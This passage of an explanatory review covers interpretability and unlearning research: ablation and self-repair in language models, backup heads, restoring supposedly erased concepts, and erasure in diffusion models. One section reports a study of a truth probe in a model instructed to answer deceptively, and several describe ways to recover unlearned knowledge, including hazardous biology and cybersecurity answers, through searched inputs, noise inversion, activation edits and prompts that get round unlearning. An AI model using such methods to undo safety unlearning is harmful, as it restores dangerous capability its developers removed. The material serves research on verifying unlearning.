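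The phrase boundaries are weaker evidence than the table suggests. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. INLP also removes only what linear classifiers find, so BERT could still have used information encoded nonlinearly. An earlier layer may also have used the boundaries before the information reached the last one.

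The choice of eraser also affects the conclusion. Removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8. *LEACE* also erased this information from every layer in sequence in several larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no effect. An eraser that made larger edits raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depended on parts of speech. Even LEACE may have exaggerated this dependence in Pythia 12B, where the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 of a method that ignores context.

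Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked the features of an SAE once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

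Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer for 12.1% of statements. Ablating the 16 closest to the probe's direction reversed it for 6.1%, although this removed more than twice as much of the activation and shifted the probe's reading over three times as far. Ablating 16 random features, again a weak control, reversed it for 0.8%.

The model did use what the probe read, although the title suggests otherwise. Projecting out the probe's whole direction reversed 18.1% of the answers. Suppressing sixteen features chosen for both their match with the probe and their typical strength reversed 17.6%. The problem was therefore with choosing features without considering whether they are ever active, rather than with the probe itself. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and about four in five answers stayed the same even without the probe's direction.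 The model may have favored those answers by a wide enough margin that removing the direction did not reverse them, or it may have relied on information that the probe did not capture.

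## Is the concept still in the model after it stops appearing in the output?

In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, later layers may have partly compensated for the loss of the truth probe's direction. Such compensation is common in language models, so an answer can survive the ablation of something that normally helps produce it. An answer that disappears is also hard to interpret, because restoring a few features or briefly retraining the model sometimes brings it back.

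### Compensation within a single run

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation after the monster that grew new heads to replace any that were cut off. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP part, which processes each word separately. Both add to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each part directly added to the raw score of the model's answer. They compared this direct effect with how far the score fell when they replaced the part's output with its output on a different prompt.

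The researchers expected ablating a layer to lower the leading answer's score by at least that layer's direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. For most layers, the score fell by less. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the score than usual, and MLPs in the last layers, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. One earlier suggestion was that models learn to compensate because dropout randomly switches parts of them off during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

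In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in ordinary text by ablating single attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention layer). In one of their examples, a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation.

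Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything else counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right word's score is 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27, so rescaling offsets almost half of the 0.5 loss even though no other part of the model behaves differently. By a rough measure, Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

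Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose an early part of the model adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the early part also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. A small number of neurons accounted for much of the anti-erasure, but they differed between prompts.

Neither rescaling nor anti-erasure requires a second copy of the missing information or rebuilds it. Rescaling can preserve an answer by increasing the effect of the remaining support for it, and anti-erasure can do so by reducing the effects that suppress it.

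### Backups and counterweights

Some parts of a model seem to act as backups for others. The standard example is a task in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

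Ablating only the main heads or only their backups therefore understates the role of the ablated group. Gong and colleagues look for backups by finding heads whose ablation has a larger effect once the main heads are removed. Their method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. After removing the main heads, they held the selected heads at their normal outputs. The right name's lead fell sharply, so the selected heads did much of the compensating.

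Gong and colleagues describe such backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied this signal λ from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured how much later directions supported the right verdict:

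support = own + γλ

Here "own" is what a direction contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is its response to the signal. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others well. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then jump. For 52 directions γ was negative, so they counteracted the signal even in the intact model.

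A direction with own = 2 and γ = −2 gives no support when λ is 1 and support of 2 when λ is 0. It would look dormant in the intact model even though it follows the same rule throughout, so the two accounts may describe the same thing. Seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task also followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. But their evidence for larger models comes from one task, and they chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

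Parts of a model often oppose each other in ordinary runs, too. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, and it cancelled more when that layer had added more. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature enormously before the output changes.

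*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found less compensation in larger models, which might be expected to have more backups. It tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, on the name task and compared them using ablations that reduced the right name's lead by 0.5. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
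|---|---|---|
| Opposition to the right name before ablation | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Lead removed by ablation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss left after the opposition weakens | about 0.14 | almost 0.45 |
| Final loss | −0.05 (a slight gain) | 0.38 |

The small model had more opposition that could be released, and its other heads also compensated more. If this holds for other tasks, a single ablation is more informative in a large model than in a small one, and compensation may partly explain some of the null results from small models. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend in a second model family, but they studied only one ability, and today's leading models are far larger than 12 billion parameters.

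### Does the concept return, or only the answer?

These measurements all concern answer scores, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also restore the missing features. The clearest example of a model restoring a concept comes from Ouro, a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that removing the direction for a concept in the prompt at all the chosen layers left 71% of Ouro's answers intact. Removing it only in the second loop left all 42 answers intact, because later loops derived the concept again.

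When the researchers removed ten directions in the second loop, only 6 of the 42 answers survived. But these were the ten directions that best reconstructed the whole activation, so removing them probably removed much more than the concept.

Models without loops can also rebuild a concept in later layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed concept directions at one place at a time in several models, and even at the best place the concept only partly disappeared from the final layer. An early ablation leaves more layers in which the model can rebuild the concept. In two models, removing the direction at several places at once worked less well than removing it at the single best place, possibly because the earlier edits shift the activations, so a direction measured in the intact model no longer matches the concept.

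### Putting the features back

Jang and colleagues' restoration test works in the opposite direction. Their network sorts pictures into ten classes, and birds were one of the classes they had it unlearn. In three of its middle layers, they used an SAE to find the 20 features that best separated birds from the other classes. Setting these features to zero in the original network cut its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and left its accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged. So zeroing a few features can be enough to remove "bird" from the output, although they chose features that mark birds as a whole rather than parts such as feathers or beaks.

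They then applied 12 unlearning methods to the original network and moved the 20 features back towards their original strengths. The table shows how often five of the edited networks recognised birds.

| Unlearning method | Before restoration | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a pretrained network without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
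| Training with random labels for birds | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Further training on the other classes | 46.9% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 94.0% |
| Imitating a deliberately poor network on birds | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Resetting layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods suppress the class and that resetting layers deletes it. They explain the retraining result by noting that the network had already seen millions of other pictures in pretraining. It could have learned to represent birds then, and further training without birds did not penalize that representation.

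However, the test itself may give the edited network the answer. The features are almost a label for "bird", and their restored strengths come from the original network's response to the same picture. Jang and colleagues also set α to 10, which pushes the strengths far past their original values. If a feature has strength 3 in the original network and 1 in the edited one, its new strength is 1 + 10 × (3 − 1) = 21, seven times the original.

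The retrained network had no pictures labelled "bird" in its retraining, yet, oddly, it outputs that label almost every time when the features are restored. The boosted features may push the activation so far from the nine classes used in retraining that the network outputs "bird" by elimination. A useful control would inject the same features into a network that was never trained on birds, even in pretraining. High accuracy there would mean that the injection itself was creating the answer.

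The result for resetting layers raises the opposite doubt, because restoration could fail even if earlier layers still represented birds perfectly. If the reset layers were the ones after the injection, and they have not been trained on birds since, they would have no way to turn bird features into the answer "bird". Amplifying the edited network's own bird features, without using any strengths from the original, would better test whether those features survived.

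### Traces left in the weights

Another approach is to look for the concept in the model's weights. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed vector of output weights that it adds to the residual stream, and comparing this vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it promotes. One such vector promotes "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, collected 285 of these "concept vectors" from the language models Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They kept a vector only if damaging it changed the model's answers about its concept much more than its answers about other concepts.

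They then unlearned each concept with several methods and measured how far its vector had changed. The overlap in the table compares the 200 words the vector promotes most before and after unlearning, and a value of 0.98 means 198 of the 200 are the same. The last two columns compare the model's answers after unlearning with its original ones, and a value of 1 means they are identical.

| Method, in Llama 2 7B | Overlap of promoted words | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
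|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the concept while preserving other text | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Editing the weights of several MLP layers | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Damaging the concept vector alone | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Training against the concept drastically changed the model's answers but barely changed the vector. Damaging that one vector, out of about 350,000 in the model, changed answers about the concept less than training did but left other answers nearly intact. Hong and colleagues had used the same questions to choose vectors whose damage had selective effects, which partly explains this contrast. They also acknowledge that other weights probably store part of each concept.

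The unchanged vector matters because the edited model still activates it. On questions about ten of the concepts, the vector's average strength fell only from 2.50 to 2.14 after training against the concept, so most of the change in the model's answers must have come from somewhere else. Prompts designed to get round the unlearning raised the strength to as much as 3.51, but they also raised it in the original model, to 4.02, so the increase does not show that they specifically reversed the unlearning.

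### How quickly does a removed concept return?

A model can regain a concept through brief retraining after losing the neurons most closely associated with it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find names in text, ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, and deleted the top half. In DistilBERT, a score that penalizes both missed names and false alarms fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then rose to 0.92 after two retraining passes through the data. The neurons that now responded most to places tended to be in earlier layers, and many had responded to similar things before.

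This experiment doesn't show whether the network recovered the concept or learned it again, because the retraining data contained labelled place names. Deleting half the neurons is also a very imprecise edit. In another of the models, DistilGPT2, deleting the same number at random lowered the score even more, so the chosen neurons weren't especially important to that model's performance. The experiment is better evidence that a network can move a concept to new neurons than that the concept survived the deletion.

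Deeb and Roger's method avoids this problem because it never retrains the model on the facts it tests. For facts learned in pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method they tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Doshi and Stickland (2024) likewise found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods.

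### Relearning when the weights are readable

In a large language model, nobody can read off from the weights exactly what remains of a concept. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks with only two layers, in which this is possible. Each network receives a list of variables that are either true or false and decides whether a formula like this one is true:

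(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

Each bracket, or clause, represents a concept, and its variables are the component features. These concepts have strict definitions, like "bachelor", with no typical or borderline members. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on all the variables of one clause, so a researcher can see where the network detects that clause, while other neurons cancel false positives.

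Kodama and colleagues used three methods to remove one or two clauses from each network. Gradient ascent runs training backwards on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains the network to detect the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the clause but still detected the others.

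They then trained each edited network for up to 60 rounds and recorded when it first detected 80% of the cases that satisfied the removed clause. For formulas whose clauses shared no variables, the table gives the median number of rounds among the runs that reached 80%.

| Removal method | Trained on the removed clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
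| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 17 | all runs failed | all runs failed |

The last column is the most informative. Training on the removed clause restored it in every network, including the distilled ones, which started from random weights and had not previously been trained on any example of it. Fast relearning from direct examples is therefore weak evidence that a concept was still in the model. Recovery after training on the other clauses distinguishes the methods much better, because those examples contain no information about the removed clause.

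Training on the other clauses restored the concept more reliably when clauses shared variables. Networks failed to recover in only 17% of runs after gradient ascent and in none after the task-vector method. This fits the idea that shared component features help a network rebuild a concept, although the distilled networks still failed to recover in 94% of runs.

The weights suggest why the methods differ. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the weights for the removed clause pointing in almost exactly the same direction as before, so a small change had been enough to stop the network detecting it. In the distilled networks, the corresponding weights were unrelated to the originals. This is weak evidence by itself that the distilled networks did not have the clause, because a network trained from a new random start could store it in different neurons. Their failure to recover is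 better evidence.

It is more surprising that the distilled networks failed when their training data included the removed clause. Kodama and colleagues suggest that these networks had organised their weights around the remaining clauses, leaving no easy way to add another. The training may also have been too slow or too short, since its steps were 50 times smaller than those in the distillation and it lasted only 60 rounds.

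Kodama and colleagues also asked whether recovery from other clauses was random drift or a reversal of the edit. For each neuron and clause, they measured how much of the change during recovery lay along the line of the change during removal, with 1 meaning all of it. The averages for removed clauses were between 0.98 and 1. A random change would average about 0.4 for a clause with four variables and 0.3 for one with eight.

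They take this as evidence of directed reversal, but the high values could have another cause. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so almost any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together. Both changes would then lie along the same line even if they had nothing else in common. Clauses that nobody had tried to remove often had values nearly as high, which fits this explanation. Random drift seems unlikely, but the measure does not show that the network was specifically undoing the removal.

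Another weakness is that the 80% threshold counts only correct detections, so a network that answered "true" to everything would pass. Kodama and colleagues measured false alarms separately but did not include them in the recovery times. Some of the recovery from other clauses could therefore be due to the network answering "true" more readily.

### False signs of removal and recovery

Test scores can also exaggerate how much an edit removed. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) retrained a language model to weaken its activations along SAE feature directions associated with cybersecurity. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell from 43% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the edit had mostly stopped the model from writing. When Seo and Kim had the model write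 its own answers to 100 questions, 91 were empty. Weakening random directions instead produced 90 empty answers.

A higher test score after an intervention may not mean that the lost knowledge has returned. In a 2026 test, two unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B scored 28% and 34% on questions about hazardous biology, compared with 73% for the original model. Editing their activations raised the scores to 54% and 58%, more than half of the way back to the original score. The tester then read a small sample of the models' responses to questions they now got right. Only 40% of the responses from one version and 47% from the other gave an explanation that supported the chosen answer. The rest contradicted it, made no sense, or gave the right letter without support.

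Unlearning had also damaged the models' writing. Even for questions they answered correctly both before and after the intervention, only 63% and 60% of the explanations supported the answer. So some of the poor explanations are probably due to this damage and don't show that the recovery was false.

The same test included a version that improved from 26% to 54% on biology after training on school mathematics. Its score on general knowledge rose about as much, from 25% to 55%. The mathematics problems could hardly have taught it biology, so that knowledge must have been in the weights already. The unlearning seems to have hidden it by breaking the model's ability to answer any kind of question.

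## Can a suppressed concept be rebuilt from examples, subtypes or descriptions?

When a concept returns after retraining, the model may have relearned some of it then. Testing the edited model with different inputs avoids this problem because the weights don't change. A model that no longer responds to a concept's name may still respond to a subtype, part of an example or a description. But these inputs can also contain the concept, so if it returns, either the model kept it or the input supplied it.

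### Cars without vehicles

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used subtypes to test concept erasure in Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Their benchmark, SEE, sorts 79 everyday objects into 11 broad categories and describes each object by size, colour and material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, giving 64 prompts per object (4 × 4 × 4), from "car" to "small red metallic car", and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods and generated four images per prompt from each edited model. They used an image classifier and three models that answer questions about images to identify what each image showed.

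Before erasure, the target and its variants appeared in about 92% of the images that should have shown them. Afterwards they appeared in 23% to 35%, depending on the method. The object disappeared most reliably when the prompt was close to the erased word and returned more often as the prompt gained attributes. In one example, every method removed "a bird" but still produced a red bird.

That would be odd if the methods had removed the model's representation of birds, since "red bird" contains the word "bird". It makes more sense if each method suppressed the concept only for a particular group of prompts. The effect of the edit weakened with distance from the erased word, much as similarity falls with distance from a remembered case in Nosofsky's formula. This comparison is an interpretation, because Saha and colleagues did not set out to test psychological accounts.

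Erasing a broad category had even less effect on its members. After the methods erased "vehicle", the classifier still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the images for cars, buses and other subtypes, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, this figure stayed above 80% for every method. (Saha and colleagues give the count as six in one place and eight in another.) The methods did best on "kitchen" and "indoor", where the figure fell to between 57% and 66%. The reason is unclear, since the figure for "outdoor", a similar label, stayed at 89% or more.

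If the concept "car" contained "vehicle" as a part, erasing "vehicle" should have damaged "car". The exemplar account fits the result better, since a category made up of remembered instances could survive the loss of its name. A simpler explanation is that the methods changed how the model responds to the word "vehicle" but not what it knows about vehicles. In that case the model had nothing to rebuild, and the result is weak evidence about how it stores categories.

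Listing a concept's variants for erasure helps remove the concept. Saha and colleagues removed couches more reliably by erasing 63 variants of "couch" one after another than by erasing all 63 at once, though with two methods the model still produced couch-like objects.

Attributes sometimes remained after the object they described was erased. Saha and colleagues used prompts with two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird, and erased the first. The second object wrongly had the first one's attribute in about 35% of images before erasure and in 52% to 62% afterwards. One image made after erasure showed a wooden bird and no bench. This is consistent with Shumailov and colleagues' point that "striped" has to stay in a model that loses "tiger", although here the remaining attribute appeared on a different object.

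The edited models also became worse at drawing things they were supposed to keep, with accuracy falling from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. Some of the success at erasing concepts may therefore come from general damage, because a model that often fails to draw what the prompt asks for will also draw fewer birds.

### Finishing a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit could stop such a model from drawing a church. In avoidance, the edit interferes with the guidance, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches, but the model could still draw one. In destruction, the edit makes pictures of churches unlikely whatever the prompt. The guidance still works, but it now leads to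 the nearest thing to a church that the model can draw.

To tell these apart, they tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. In one test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. In another, they added extra noise at every step, so that the process could depart from its usual path, and kept the best of several attempts. They also searched automatically for inputs that would make the edited model produce the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in the results.

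| Erasure method | Name alone | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Input found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 71.2% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 58.2% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
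| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.6% |

All seven methods look successful when tested only with the concept's name, but the other tests reveal differences between them. Lu and colleagues place UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u under avoidance and gradient ascent under destruction. UCE and ESD-x change only the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, so it is not surprising that the model could still draw the concept.

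The remaining methods gave mixed results. STEREO resisted the search, but the concept returned in a fifth of the pictures when the model started from ones already ten steps into generation. The task-vector method did well on most tests, yet a model edited this way could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of van Gogh's painting was missing. RECE resisted one kind of adversarial prompt, but the concept returned when the model was given half-finished pictures. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

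Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the erased concept. As they increased the strength of gradient ascent or the task-vector edit, the images tended to settle on one substitute, while the two ESD methods produced a wider variety. This fits the distinction between removing a concept and avoiding it, because if the concept is missing but the guidance towards it is intact, the model should keep generating the same nearby concept. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

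A half-finished picture from the original model may already contain much of the church, so this test gives the edited model part of the answer, as Jang and colleagues' restoration test did. The low scores for gradient ascent show that the half-finished picture is not enough without some contribution from the edited model. However, those scores may partly reflect a general loss of drawing ability, since the model could draw unrelated things only 52% of the time after gradient ascent, compared with 75% after UCE.

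The test with missing parts is harder to interpret because the researchers ran the classifier on the whole picture, including the part they had left in place. It recognised the concept at least 62% of the time for every method. On a separate measure that covered only the filled-in area, UCE's additions were closest to the concept and STEREO's were furthest from it, which roughly agrees with the other tests.

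The models on the avoidance side resemble the patient who could say almost nothing about a rhinoceros when given its name but described it well from a picture. They also resemble Farah and McClelland's network after it lost its connections from names to visual meaning. In both cases, the knowledge survived but one route to it was lost. The prototype, exemplar and theory accounts all allow a person to complete a partial instance, whether from a typical pattern, a similar memory or an inferred cause, so these results don't favour any of them.

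### From a picture back to noise

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, gave edited models even more information about the erased concept. They took pictures of an erased concept, such as churches or parachutes, and ran the generation process backwards to find noise that could have produced each picture. They then ran the edited model forwards from that noise. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, the edited models generally reproduced the pictures well, with a typical error of about 6% of the full brightness range or less.

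A model might be able to produce almost any picture from a sufficiently strange starting point, so Rusanovsky and colleagues also checked whether the noise was ordinary. They calculated how likely each starting point was, and compared the erased concept with a reference set of unrelated pictures:

relative distance = (distance of the erased concept's noise from ordinary noise) / (distance of the reference pictures' noise from ordinary noise)

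A value of 1 means that pictures of the erased concept are about as accessible as any others. Thorough erasure should give a much higher value, such as the 43 that Rusanovsky and colleagues use as an illustration. The highest value they found was 2.49, for parachutes, and some were below 1. In a further test, they found at least ten starting points, far apart, for each picture, so blocking one would not be enough.

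These results are weaker evidence about concepts than the title suggests. The researchers derived the starting noise from the picture, and its 16,384 numbers can carry a great deal of information about that picture. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares and shuffled them, a model that had supposedly lost the concept of a church could partly reproduce the result, though it presumably had no concept of a shuffled church. The reproduction was worse than that of a natural picture, with an error of about 18%, and the noise was less likely, so their measures do distinguish the two. The experiment shows that an edited model can still readily make pictures of churches, but it doesn't show that the model represents them as churches.

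### Deducing what was removed

In language models, a removed fact may follow from facts that remain. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that no longer states that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who obtains these two facts can work out the third. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

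They call a fact k deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

K is everything the model knew, U is what the edit removed, R is a set of rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules. For the test, the researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about families. They trained four language models on the facts and used four unlearning methods to remove each of 55 relationships separately.

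For each target, the researchers worked out several minimal sets of facts. The target can no longer be deduced once every fact in one of these sets is removed, but it can if any one of them is kept. A method's recall is the share of the best-matching minimal set that it removed, and its accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. No method reached 0.8 on both measures in any model. Among results with a recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent in Llama 2 7B. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but preventing its deduction can require removing more than ten facts.

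Even with a recall of 0.8, the target may still be deducible, because one intact route is enough. However, Wu and colleagues calculated what follows from the rules and did not test whether the edited models drew the conclusions themselves. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) replaces the fixed rules with a powerful language model, which judges whether the removed fact follows from related facts extracted from the edited model.

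Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for the smallest set of supporting facts to remove in two larger models, using facts about Harry Potter. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can recover it from their parents. Suppose that the model's confidence in the four relevant facts is as follows:

- Arthur is Ron's father: 0.9
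- Arthur is Ginny's father: 0.6
- Molly is Ron's mother: 0.8
- Molly is Ginny's mother: 0.7

There are two routes from Ron to Ginny, one through each parent, and removing one fact from a route breaks it. The paper's method, a minimum cut, breaks every route while removing the least total confidence. Here it would remove the two facts about Ginny, whose confidences add up to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The model would keep the facts about Ron's parents but lose those about Ginny's, which nobody had asked to remove.

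Wang and colleagues measured how far each edit weakened the routes. A route scores 1 if the edited model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise the score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the route's weakest fact. The table gives the results for one of their five unlearning methods, which trains the model to make the removed answers less likely and to preserve other facts.

| Model | Facts removed | Weakening of routes | Nearby answers unchanged |
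|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut is a useful compromise in Qwen but leaves many routes open in Gemma. It can break only the routes that the search found, and the search missed some. It also became less effective with more targets. In Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

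With the other four unlearning methods, removing the targets alone gave Qwen scores of 0.79 to 0.84. So these methods weakened most of the routes without aiming at the supporting facts. One reason may be that the targets were well-connected facts about the same characters, so some targets probably supported others.

Like Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested whether the supporting facts survived rather than whether the edited model combined them, so both experiments measure what someone could deduce from the model's remaining knowledge. A model that reasons step by step before answering might well combine the facts itself, but that needs a separate test.

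Of the psychological accounts, the theory account is closest to this kind of rebuilding, because someone who knows how things are connected can infer a missing property. The match is loose, since family relationships follow from definitions as much as from causes, and a fact about two people is not a concept like "bird". But removal faces a similar problem. The model also uses the links that allow the inference for other tasks, so removing them makes it worse at those tasks.

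### Clues scattered through the training data

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could infer something that developers had censored from its training data, using clues in the remaining data rather than in the prompt. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". No document said what City 50337 was, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The model could still say that it was Paris, that it was in France and what people eat there, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky answers.

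When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of these documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. However, they did not let it reason step by step, and the models in this experiment are now old. Current models would probably do much better from the prompt alone. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) continues this work by studying inferences that draw on facts from earlier training.

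This experiment is weaker evidence about rebuilding a removed concept than it appears, because the model already had a concept of Paris, with all its associated facts about France and French food, and inferred that a new label belonged to it. If an edit had deleted "Paris", the distances could still have placed City 50337 in northern France, but they could not have supplied facts about its museums or history.

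### Was the concept ever in the model?

A user might also try to restore the concept of a tiger by describing one to a model that has lost it. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment on this. Success would not show that the edited model had kept any of the concept, because the same description would also work on a model that had never learned about tigers.

The facts the model adds to the description are more informative. If it can only repeat that the animal is big, striped and a cat, the user has supplied the concept. If it adds that the animal lives in Asia and swims well, that knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the model just could not reach it from the word "tiger". This test would need facts that the model could not guess from lions or other cats. Laurence and Margolis view a concept as an atom with links. On that view, the description would be reaching the old atom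 through one of its remaining links, whereas a model without the atom would have to make a new one.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (*Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, 2025) tested the easiest case, in which the prompt contains the answer. They took two small language models that had learned about invented authors, applied six unlearning methods to make the models forget some of these authors, and then asked about them with the relevant fact in the prompt. Most of the edited models did much worse than the originals. In Gemma 2B, the drop ranged from about 15% to 100%. For example, when a prompt stated that an author grew up in Karachi, one edited model answered Tokyo.

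The most extreme case was a method called RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted material. The edited Gemma scored 0 out of 1 even with the answer in the prompt, and often produced nonsense, yet it still did well on questions about other things. A model with no knowledge of the author could have read the answer from the prompt, so this failure doesn't show deeper deletion. Some part of the edited model must still respond to these authors, because it breaks down on them and not on others with similar biographies.

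This complicates the context standard, under which a concept counts as removed only if the model cannot work it out again from context. A model can meet that standard because something now blocks it from working the concept out, and a model that has lost the concept can fail because it is still able to work it out again.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues regard this block as a defect, and they remove it by adding a third term to the quantity that unlearning minimises:

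−λ₁ × (error on removed facts) + λ₂ × (error on other facts) + λ₃ × KL(edited ‖ original)

The λs set the weight of each term. KL measures how much the edited model's predictions differ from the original's when the prompt contains the removed fact, and is zero when they are identical. The minus sign in front of the first term rewards the model for getting the removed facts wrong from memory, while the last term rewards it for using those facts when a user provides them.

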